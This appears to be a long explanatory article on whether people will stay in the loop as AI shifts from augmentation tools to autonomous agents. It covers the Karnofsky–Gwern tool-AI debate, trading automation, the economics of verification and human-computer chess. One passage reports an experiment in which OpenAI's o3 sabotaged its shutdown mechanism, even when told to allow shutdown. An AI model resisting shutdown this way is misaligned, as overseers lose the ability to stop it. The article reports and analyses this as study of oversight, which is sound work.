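# Intelligence augmentation versus autonomous AI: will humans stay in the loop?

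## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence augmentation (IA) uses machines to extend what a person can think or do, while the person still makes the decisions. The rival aim, autonomous AI, is a system, or agent, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each step. Both aims date from the early decades of computing, and the same software can often serve either. For example, a language model that drafts letters for a clerk to sign could send them itself after a small change to the program around it.

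The choice between the two aims raises questions of forecasting and safety. The forecasting question is whether systems that keep a person involved in decisions will remain the norm, or whether economic pressure will shift most decisions to machines. The safety question concerns alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what the people it serves, or people in general, want. If people keep making the decisions, the machine's own aims would seem to matter little, and augmentation might deliver alignment with no further work. People have pursued both aims in chess, medicine, driving and programming, so those fields offer some evidence.

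### Partner or replacement

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed coupling a person and a computer closely enough to work through a problem together while it was still taking shape. Computers of the time could not do this because a programmer had to foresee every alternative. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and gets an answer next week, long after the battle has ended. In his proposed partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. The machine would turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data, plot graphs and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions.

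His evidence was a log of his own working hours from 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of what he had regarded as thinking time preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting. Once he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He also noticed that, to an embarrassing extent, he had chosen problems by how much clerical work they required.

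Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" for the partnership. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He had already seen the partnership fail in some large control systems, where the remaining operators mainly did jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and so were there to help the machine.

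Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the aim its fullest early statement in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmenting the human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he needs to and find solutions. His example is an architect who works at a large screen with a computer as a "clerk". The architect excavates a hillside on the screen, tries out walls and moves the whole structure five feet. The computer calculates that one window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

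The example rests on Engelbart's theory of where intelligence sits. He treated a trained person and his tools, language and methods as one system, with processes that run wholly inside the person, wholly inside the tool, or as composites of both. He borrowed the phrase "intelligence amplification" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and used it to mean that the system as a whole gains intelligence while the person's native intelligence stays the same. The most important process for the present question is what he called the executive capability, the ability to call on the right sub-process at the right time, which covers planning, selecting and supervising. The architect has it and the clerk does not. Who holds this capability is a clearer test of augmentation than how much work the machine does. A machine could carry out nearly every sub-process and still augment a person who keeps the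 executive capability, whereas an autonomous agent takes it over.

### In, on and out of the loop

Designers describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person decides that it should. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop the action before it takes effect. For example, software that looks for stolen bank cards may flag a card and wait for a clerk to freeze it, freeze cards itself while a clerk watches and can intervene, or freeze them with no clerk involved, so that the customer is the first person to notice.

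Tool AI is a narrower idea than the human in the loop. It covers systems that only give information or advice, which a person then acts on or ignores. The software that prepares a freeze and waits for a click keeps a human in the loop, but it is more than a tool in this sense because it selects the action and carries it out after the click.

These labels describe a person's formal role, which may give them less control than it suggests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can mean that a person in the loop only slows the process down. A person on the loop needs time to notice a mistake and react. Which label applies also depends on the action being considered. A trader whose program places orders in milliseconds is out of the loop for any single order, on the loop for the program as a whole, which she can shut down, and in the loop for the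 decision to switch it on in the morning.

### The case that decisions will leave people

Craig Quiter, a software engineer who works on machine learning for self-driving cars, made a short case for expecting a drift towards autonomy in the LessWrong forum thread *What are the mostly likely ways AGI will emerge*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the thinking that people do. The participants also discuss the 2016 American election, which had taken place a few years earlier. Quiter was replying to someone more hopeful about augmentation, whose answer now contains only a dash.

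The hopeful view is that AI will develop as an extension of people, and Engelbart makes the best argument for it. People drive through traffic and run committees with tools and methods their culture has built up, not on native ability alone. In that sense, he wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" has gone on for centuries. To show how much thought depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and he asked what record-keeping, commerce and argument would have become if no better pencil had existed. On this account, the computer is another such tool, and the system it makes more capable includes a person.

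But a pencil has no executive capability, and Quiter argued from that difference. By definition, people play a smaller part in a more autonomous system, so it is less an extension of them. That is true, but it only describes what autonomous systems would be like. Quiter's argument about how many of them people will build is a separate, economic one.

Quiter argued that a system is worth more the more autonomous it is and the more significant its decisions are, which creates a large financial incentive to have important decisions made in silico (in a computer rather than a human brain). The claim about autonomy is easy to believe, because having a person make each decision adds wages and delay. The claim about significance is less certain. Mistakes in weightier decisions do more damage, and somebody has to answer for them, so a firm may automate ten thousand small decisions and keep a person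 on the one that could ruin it. A field in which automation spread from low-stakes decisions to high-stakes ones would be evidence for Quiter's claim.

*The ratio of machine decisions to human decisions has no upper limit.* Computers have no size limit comparable to the one the skull sets for brains. Let *H* be the number of decisions people make and *M* the number machines make. The number of people and their waking hours limit *H*, while *M* grows with the supply of computers. The ratio *M/H* can therefore rise without limit, and the human share, *H/(H + M)*, can fall towards zero even if people make as many decisions as before. A falling share does not by itself show that anyone has lost control of anything.

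The ceiling on *H* does limit how much machines can do if every machine action has to wait for approval. If an approval takes thirty seconds, one person can give 960 in an eight-hour day. For an agent that makes 200 choices per job, that is enough to approve every choice in fewer than five jobs a day. The obvious ways to save time are to approve only the finished result or to move the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

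Quiter found it hard to tell whether augmentation would lead to alignment, and wanted developers to build alignment mechanisms into machines ahead of time. These would be modelled on coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Quiter hoped to approximate it on a small scale now. The uncertainty about augmentation seems right, because a person with a powerful assistant pursues their own aims, which their neighbours may not share. Someone who knows the options only through a machine's description can also make every decision and still have little effect on the outcome. Still, in a passage on brain implants in the same thread, Quiter thought extending humans looked like the safest route, and urged people to stay in the loop despite "economic and time-saving temptations".

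### Three periods, field by field

Licklider described a single interim for all of thought. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), writing for the ACS research group in *Cyborg Periods*, instead expected separate transitions in separate fields, each with up to three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which may begin to help a little. In the cyborg period, the two are comparably powerful but have different strengths, so a team of both beats either alone. In the AI period, AI has overtaken people, whose contribution is negligible or harmful. At the time, Kulveit and Hadshar placed high-level organisational decisions in the human period; programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period; and chess in the AI period. They thought a field might skip the middle stage or never reach the last one, and noted that global supply chains had been in a cyborg period for decades.

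They cared about the middle stage because people have more power in it than before and can still change direction. Once AI is clearly stronger than people, it may be too late to do so. For the same reason, they thought it safer to automate alignment research before AI research in general. They also thought that human and AI teams might not use their greater power well, and that it could widen inequalities of power between people.

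A comment under *Cyborg Periods* argues that a person can make a team worse even when free to defer to the machine. Suppose the person's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9 per cent of cases, and nobody can reliably pick out the rest. In a thousand cases, following the person helps once and hurts 999 times, while ignoring the person gives up only the one gain. Unless the team can recognise that one case, it does better without the advice.

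The same comment distinguishes the three periods by how the best possible team would divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI. In the human period, the team spends all of it on people. In the AI period, it spends everything on AI, and moving even one dollar back to a person makes the result worse. In the cyborg period, the team spends on both, and would still do so if the price of either changed tenfold. The price condition separates workers who are left out because they are too expensive from those who have nothing to add. If the best team would still buy some human labour at ten times the price, that labour must provide something the AI could not.

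The commenter thought the test was still loosely defined. Even artists and philosophers use some weak AI, so someone has to decide what counts as the core of the project. People who tell a well-aligned AI what they want are valuable to it in any period, and the commenter could not say whether to count their time as part of the team's work. The test also differs from the forecast, because the test concerns what the best team would do, while what actual teams do depends on firms, customs and laws. People may keep signing off on every decision in a field where the best team would include no people, and a firm in a hurry may remove people who could still contribute a good deal.

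### What "human share" measures

The human share of decisions is the proportion of decisions in a field that people make. It can be measured in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same piece of work. Suppose an agent spends 48 minutes on a programming job, makes 200 choices and uses $8 of computing. A person paid $60 an hour then reviews the result for 12 minutes and accepts or rejects it as a whole.

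| Measure | Calculation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Count of decisions | 1 of 201 | 0.5% |
| Working time | 12 of 60 minutes | 20% |
| Money spent | $12 of $20 | 60% |
| Value at stake that a person could have stopped | the whole job | 100% |

All four figures are correct, so a claim that people make "most" or "few" of the decisions in a field means little without a stated measure. Quiter's point about the skull concerns the count, while the $1,000 test concerns money. Anyone worried about control will look first at the value at stake, because the person who makes one decision in 201 has kept a full veto.

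Each measure can mislead. The count depends on what is logged as a choice. Logging one for every line of code instead of every file may turn 200 choices into 2,000 with no change in who did what. The money figure changes with prices. If computing became ten times cheaper, the agent's part of the bill would fall to 80 cents and the human share would rise to about 94 per cent, though the reviewer would decide nothing more. The veto only lets the reviewer refuse a result. She cannot pick the design that the agent discarded at its fortieth choice, and probably never learns that it existed. If she approves everything unread, the veto measure is still 100 per cent even though she never uses her veto, and it would be more informative to know how often she rejects a result and how often she is right to do so.

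In some work, no measure will separate the person's contribution from the computer's, as Licklider expected. He described a person and a computer both finding relevant precedents, and the computer then suggesting the course that the person's intuition already favoured. He doubted that anyone could neatly say who had contributed what. Even where the contributions can be separated, their sizes can depend heavily on what is measured. Licklider's log of his own work shows that a machine that did all his searching and plotting would have done 85 per cent of his thinking, measured by time, but might not have made any of his decisions.

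## The tool AI proposal and the economic argument against it

Quiter's argument that financial incentives will move decisions into machines is one side of a dispute about tool AI that began in 2011. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was then forming a view of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted very capable AI to have goals people could live with. The institute assumed that such AI would be an agent, and Karnofsky asked why it could not be a tool. He first raised the question with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped found Skype, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. He raised it again in a long critique in 2012, the relevant part of which reappeared separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

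### Google Maps as the model

Karnofsky took Google Maps as his example. The program considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings to get another, or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions that differ only in their last step:

- A tool calculates which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. It then shows the user *A*, its likely consequences and other actions that would score well.
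- An agent makes the same calculation and carries out *A*.

A programmer who can separate a program's calculation from its last step can build it as either a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in nearly all existing software. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered by itself on television, but it could have listed its best guesses with a score for each instead. Karnofsky concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI.

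Karnofsky also expected tools to be much safer because they would have no goals. This distinguishes them from the "oracle" AI that earlier writers had discussed, a system with its own goals that its owners confine and question. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone. Its users could inspect its reasoning and test a set of goals on it before giving those goals to an agent.

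Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). A 2023 forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, summarises two of his points, that such a tool is not trivial to build and that it is not obvious people should or will develop AGI this way. Others doubted that leaving out the last step makes a system safe. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, argues that the best plan for almost any goal will use the cleverest resource the user owns, which is the tool itself, so the tool will often advise the user to let it act. One commenter objected that a tool with a finite job and an instruction to stop would not do this. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" puts no limit on what the plan contains. That exchange concerns hypothetical machines, but a firm that gets good advice from an ordinary program every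 day will eventually question the need for an employee to copy it out by hand, even if the program never suggests acting on its own.

One objection to Karnofsky's tool AI proposal was that a system has to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could propose what to collect and explain why, and that people could skip particular review steps once those steps clearly worked as intended. This is sensible engineering, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent as people approve skipping more steps.

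Some people expected a race for power to produce agents anyway. He replied that a programmer who, out of greed, let a computer act in the world before being very sure of it would be ignoring conventional wisdom, and would ignore any theory of friendly AI as well. He thought the right response was security measures against such people. This may be correct about a reckless programmer, but it does not cover a careful firm that removes one checking step a year, each time with a good record to justify it.

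### Why the slow human step becomes a bigger problem

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two replies to Karnofsky. The economic reply is that agents are worth more because they can act without waiting for a human. The other is that agents become more capable, because a system that can choose actions learns better.

The economic reply uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. Suppose a part that took a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster. Then:

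speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The term 1 − *p* is the part that stays as slow as before, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. Gwern says that removing a step that takes 10 per cent of the time raises output by at most 10 per cent, but the formula gives a rise of about 11 per cent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). In his trading example, a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, so improving the algorithm alone can at most double the speed of decisions.

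Suppose a report needs 9 hours of drafting and 1 hour of review, and AI cuts the drafting to 0.1 hours. Then *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 90, so the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 9.1, and the job takes 1.1 hours.

| | Drafting | Review | Total | Review's share | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9 h | 1 h | 10 h | 10% | 1.1 times |
| With AI | 0.1 h | 1 h | 1.1 h | 91% | 11 times |

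Before AI, skipping the review saved a firm a tenth of its time, but with AI it makes the job 11 times faster. The reviewer works as she did before, and the pressure to remove her has grown only because the rest of the work got faster.

Dropping the review saves one hour in both rows of the table, or $60 per report at $60 an hour, so the pressure to drop it varies more between firms than the table suggests. If an undetected error costs the firm $10,000, the review pays for itself when it catches a serious error in more than 1 report in 167, however long the drafting took. A firm that needs one report a day therefore has no new reason to drop the review, unless the drafts have also become better. The full factor of 11 matters to a firm whose customers pay for speed, or to one that can sell as many reports as it can produce at a price its rivals are pushing down. Even such a firm can hire ten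 reviewers to work in parallel, which costs ten wages and restores the volume, but not the speed of any single report. It can also review one report in ten, which cuts the average time to 0.2 hours but leaves the other nine unread.

Gwern thinks that users want results more than advice. He writes that people want to be at their destination without having driven there, not to be given directions. His best commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that learned by reinforcement (trial and error guided by a reward). The research's lead author said in a 2019 talk that the change was the largest single improvement from a launch in two years, because the new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations. She also said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". The improvement supports the economic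 claim, but YouTube chose the reward, so the more valuable system may serve YouTube's aims rather than its users'.

Google Maps is a poor example of a pure tool for a similar reason. Gwern points out that its owner wants user traffic and advertising revenue, tests variations on its users, and collects data on where they then drive. Many drivers follow the directions without thinking about them. When thousands do so at once, they change the road traffic that the program is predicting, sometimes for the worse. He calls Maps a "secret agent". The label stretches the word "agent", because each driver can still ignore the directions, but no driver controls how traffic moves across a whole district.

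Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots make flights safer on balance. Accident records can't show whether he is right, because they leave out the flights that pilots saved. He also mentions chess, where human partners once improved a computer's play but later introduced mistakes. He thought operational pressure was similarly reducing American drone pilots' control to a formality.

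### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Karnofsky assumed that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent without acting. Gwern disagrees, arguing that the methods that teach a system to act also help it think, and he describes the levels at which this happens.

Within a single computation, a neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to work on a hard case. During training, it can choose which examples to study and how much to adjust itself after each. It can also request the data it lacks, such as more photographs of cats if it has seen 99 of dogs and only one of a cat. Automated search can also design the network itself. At the outermost level, the system can run experiments in the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was first trained to predict the moves in records of human games. According to Gwern, that made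 it as good as a professional, and playing against itself made it superhuman.

A program that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With random tests, it needs about a thousand results. If it can choose each test, it tries the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the answer and repeats, so ten tests are enough. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/*ε* to log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the error it can tolerate. Gwern takes this result from a survey of the field and says that it holds for a toy problem; real data rarely divide so neatly.

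Only some of these examples count against tool AI. A network that chooses where to look in a photograph is choosing only how to compute, and it can still show a person its answer and stop. Karnofsky's definition allows the calculation to be as sophisticated as needed. The distinction between tool and agent matters only when the choice affects something outside the computer, as with new experiments, new data or a robot arm that has to try a grip thousands of times before it learns one. A person could approve each trial, as Karnofsky proposes, but the system would then learn only as fast as the person approved trials. The part of the learning argument that counts against tools therefore depends on human approval being slow.

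The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the learning argument on different grounds. He argues that intelligence comes mostly from training on a fixed body of data to predict what comes next, because a developer cannot make trillions of adjustments to a model that must act and wait for a reward before each one. He described the chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation as an "intelligence forklift", a large predictor that took 99.9 per cent of the computing, with a light adapter on top. On this view, agents are a specialised use of a predictor that is not itself an agent. Barak accepts that people will build agents, and he does not claim that a person must stay in the loop.

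Barak was right about how those models were built, though developers have since spent much more computing on reinforcement learning. But if the predictor takes 99.9 per cent of the computing and the adapter 0.1 per cent, whoever owns an excellent tool can turn it into an agent with very little extra computing, which makes his account less reassuring than it sounds. Karnofsky's separable last step has the same implication, because a developer who leaves it out can easily add it later.

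Karnofsky moved towards Gwern's position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he said he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool, and modern networks are hard to inspect, which removes much of the transparency he had counted on. He still thought the tool approach had potential. His stronger reasons were about people. He had expected AI researchers to have good arguments against the institute, perhaps including the tool argument, but found that they did not.

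The 2023 forum post looking back on the debate credits Karnofsky with foreseeing systems that mostly answer questions, but judges that Gwern's prediction was winning because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. One commenter on the post thought the agents were also turning out less dangerous than the 2012 debate had assumed, since a language model told to fill a cauldron would use common sense and not flood the room. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites a later experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A tool that only prints text can't reach a shutdown script, so Karnofsky's argument for the safety of tools has held up better than his forecast that people would stick to tools.

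### Testing the proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can limit itself to giving answers, and it can do better by acting when actions help. The proof relies on the fact that the best option in a set is never worse than the best option in any of its subsets.

That last statement is true, but it concerns the best available option, and an agent takes the option it *estimates* to be best. Suppose advice is always worth 10 to the user. Acting is worth 12 when it goes well, which is nine times in ten, and −100 when it goes badly, so its average value is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100, or 0.8. An agent that puts the chance of failure at 1 per cent will estimate the value of acting at 10.88 and choose to act, leaving the user far worse off on average than with the tool. Gwern addresses this by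 requiring that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for later gains to make up for the losses from its experiments. The proof therefore holds for an agent that has already learned where its actions do harm, but a bank or a hospital would bear the losses while the agent learned.

The proof also compares the agent with the tool alone, but in practice a person uses the tool, and that person may know things that are not in the data and can refuse to act. An agent could match that pair by consulting the person at the right moments, but only if it can detect when it needs to. The comparison also uses a single scale of value. If the parameter the agent maximises differs from what the user wants, a larger set of options gives it more ways to raise the parameter in ways that harm the user. Some buyers will also pay for a system that cannot act, rather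 than an agent that is able to act but does not, just as a shop may prefer a till that its staff cannot open without a sale.

So the proof supports the claim that as agents learn where their actions go wrong, there should be fewer fields in which tools do better. It does not show that agents will beat tools in any particular field at any particular time.

### Trading without approval

A slow human step is the greatest disadvantage in securities trading, because a price may last for less time than a person needs to read it. Around 2012, high-frequency firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were commonly estimated to make up about half of American share trading by volume. Their share of orders was even higher because these programs cancel most of the orders they place, so by count people had handed nearly all individual trading decisions to software.

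On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software for routing orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, where an obsolete function became active again. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million and soon had to sell itself to a competitor.

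The disaster did not surprise Gwern, because no profitable firm of this kind could afford many people in its loops, and people outside the loop struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. Approving those trades at thirty seconds each would have taken one person more than 4,000 working days. Knight did have people *on* the loop, but they made things worse. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly.

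The episode also undermines the idea that a firm can automate its small decisions and leave any ruinous one to a person. Knight was ruined by the combined effect of 4 million small trades. None was large enough to ruin the firm alone, so there was no single ruinous decision for a person to review.

In response, regulators relied on limits that people set in advance and machines enforce, rather than putting people back into each trade. A 2010 rule already required brokers to have automatic checks that block orders that exceed a set amount of capital or look like errors, and the regulator fined Knight $12 million because its checks were inadequate. Since 2013, American exchanges have also kept each share's price within a band around its recent average, and they pause trading in the share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. If the S&P 500 index of large companies falls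 7 per cent in a day, the whole market stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent it closes until the next day. In the exchange that GiveWell published, Tallinn had suggested something similar for AI, "tripwires" that would shut a system down if it strayed from expected behaviour. These would be hidden from the AI, whereas traders know where the market's limits are.

A circuit breaker of this kind gives people the time they lacked at Knight. They decide what counts as abnormal, and when it happens they get a few minutes to look. This is real control, but much weaker than approval, because a program that loses money slowly and within its limits never trips the breaker.

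Trading is an extreme case because speed is worth more there than almost anywhere else and the results show up immediately as profits or losses. In most work, nobody can tell within 45 minutes that something has gone wrong.

### What it costs to check

Catalini and colleagues build an economic model around that difference. For every task they compare a cost to automate, which falls as computing and recorded knowledge grow, with a cost to verify. The verification cost of a task is:

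*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the true result of the work is known, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee the result, but it also raises the wage. If an expert with twice the experience charges two and a half times as much, checking is quicker but costs 25 per cent more.

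Firms automate a task when a machine is cheaper than a worker, and they can verify the result when the cost of checking fits their budget. In the model, tasks that meet only the first condition fall in the "runaway risk zone." Its measure of the danger is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This difference can understate the problem. Suppose that out of ten tasks, machines can do six cheaply and people can afford to verify five, but only three tasks are in both groups. The difference is one task in ten, yet machines can cheaply do three tasks that nobody can afford to verify.

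The model explains why chat, pictures and short pieces of code came first, since a user can judge them in seconds. Checking limits how much machine work is useful, which makes the people who check valuable and might seem to favor tools over agents. The paper's conclusion is more pessimistic. A firm that skips the check keeps the savings and passes part of the risk to others, so unverified deployment becomes rational for each firm even where it is bad for all of them. The paper also predicts that the supply of checkers will shrink, because automation removes the junior work in which people gain the experience needed to check. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure verification costs in any industry. It also assumes that unverified machine work adds nothing to useful output, which is too strict, since much work that nobody checks is fine.

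People accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable costs of an AI agent for banking customer service, according to a widely repeated figure from the consulting firm McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, made up 20 to 25 per cent. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a column by a software company's executive, repeats the figure for people. McKinsey says this split is common for such agents, but does not say how many banks it looked at or how it counted the costs.

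The figure seems to be a reason to remove the people. Free tokens would save the bank at most a quarter of the variable cost, while ending oversight would save about three times as much. As tokens get cheaper, oversight makes up a larger share of the remaining cost, as in the drafting example. McKinsey accordingly advises firms to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify the reviews that need expensive people.

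But variable costs are only part of the total cost. In another of McKinsey's examples, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, which suggests a variable cost of around $2 per customer. If the same split applied, oversight would make up about $1.45 of that $2, or between a quarter and three eighths of the total cost at the smaller volume. McKinsey also estimates that agents can cut the full cost of opening an account from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. On those figures, a bank can keep its reviewers and still save about 80 per cent. McKinsey expects risk experts to review only 10 to 20 per cent of the runs. The figure therefore shows a strong incentive to check less, but at a bank that has already stopped checking most cases and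 still thinks the remaining checks are worth paying for.

### Slow adoption and who pays for mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such incentives work quickly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates four things that forecasts tend to merge. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms, customs and laws to change. They find that diffusion is slow where safety is critical. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that a big gap separates models from products, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

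Gwern's argument is mostly about the invention of agents and the motive to adopt them. He grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that constant pressure does not determine the result. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, rejects the idea that one can deduce a technology's social effects from its logic. It notes that the election manipulation many people predicted has not materialised, while the popularity of AI companions surprised almost everyone.

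The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because slow diffusion affects when people leave the loop more than whether they do. But it also gives lawmakers and insurers time to decide who pays for mistakes, and that decision can determine whether people stay. If the $60 review catches a $10,000 error in 2 of every 100 reports, each review prevents $200 of damage on average. A firm that bears the whole loss will keep the reviewer, however fast the drafting becomes. If customers bear nine tenths of the loss, the review saves the firm only $20, and the firm will drop it.

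## Chess: from human and computer teams to computers alone

Whether a firm should keep its human reviewer depends partly on whether she improves the work. Chess has a longer record of what people add to computers' work than most fields, because people and engines (the programs that choose chess moves) have played together in tournaments since the 1990s and every game has a clear result. Kulveit and Hadshar counted chess as a field where human and computer teams once had an advantage over computers alone but no longer do. There is good evidence that teams had this advantage, but the evidence that they have lost it entirely is weaker.

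### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He responded by proposing "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but still chooses every move. In June 1998 he played the first such match against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and used the engine Fritz 5, and the six-game match ended 3–3. Kasparov said afterwards that a game was over once a player had a winning position, presumably because the engine kept that player from blundering.

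In freestyle chess, a team could include any number of people and computers and consult whatever it liked within the time limit. According to *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), by the chess software company ChessBase, two amateurs with three computers won a tournament that year against teams of strong grandmasters. Steven Cramton had an American rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen one of 1398. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the points, so Cramton alone could expect roughly one point from 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

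The amateurs' skill probably lay in handling computers. Stephen and Cramton write in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* that Stephen has a master's degree in statistics and a job in database administration.

The same tournament went badly for computers without much human help. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that two versions of the supercomputer Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals. The one unaided machine that reached them lost heavily to a grandmaster with a less powerful computer. ChessBase also noted that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, but that count means little unless we know how many such teams entered. A match from the same period is more persuasive. Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess whose rating in ordinary chess never passed 2128,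 played Hydra over many months, won two games and drew a third.

The advantage soon became harder to see. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reported that a team running on Hydra won the second tournament in the series. In the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in a qualifying stage with 112 entrants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It then finished sixth of ten in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that the winner was a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who had written the engine Rybka. Teams could therefore still win in 2007, though Rajlich, as the author of a leading engine, may have had a better program as well as better judgment.

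Gwern describes the human role shrinking over these years. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later players, often not grandmasters, relied mostly on engines and picked among their suggestions, and those choices still won many games. From about 2007, by his account, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. People could still contribute by preparing openings, the first moves of a game, which a team can study for weeks beforehand.

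In May 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the best machine. That spring an engine won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human and computer team came third. By then the 2005 result was well known outside chess. An American deputy defence secretary had spoken of "centaur warfighting", after the players' nickname for such teams, and in 2018 the writer James Bridle still claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

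### Three years of draws

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to improve on an engine's play, because they have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines. If human judgment still adds something, the players with better judgment should win games.

Correspondence chess champions used to win more of their games. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, which ended in 1968, with 12 more wins than losses. In the 32nd final, Jon Edwards of the United States had only two wins and 14 draws, and took the title on a tie-break over three others with the same score. The forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counted 119 draws in 136 games, and one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of the 17 decisive games.

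The 33rd final ended in August 2025 without a single game won through play. The federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly. Ten people share the title. A year later, the next final was just over half finished, and Tani (2026) wrote in that year's report that all its completed games were "unfortunately" draws.

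| World championship final | Games finished | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 32nd, without Bock's games | 120 | 116 | 96.7% |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
| 33rd, without the ten wins due to Dronov's death | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| 34th (by August 2026) | about 57 of 105 | about 57 | 100% |

Many other strong tournaments have similar results, with around 98 per cent of games drawn, according to Nickel (2025) in *Not all draws are the same*. Kaan, in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, says that with the best engines every game is a draw unless a player enters a move wrongly.

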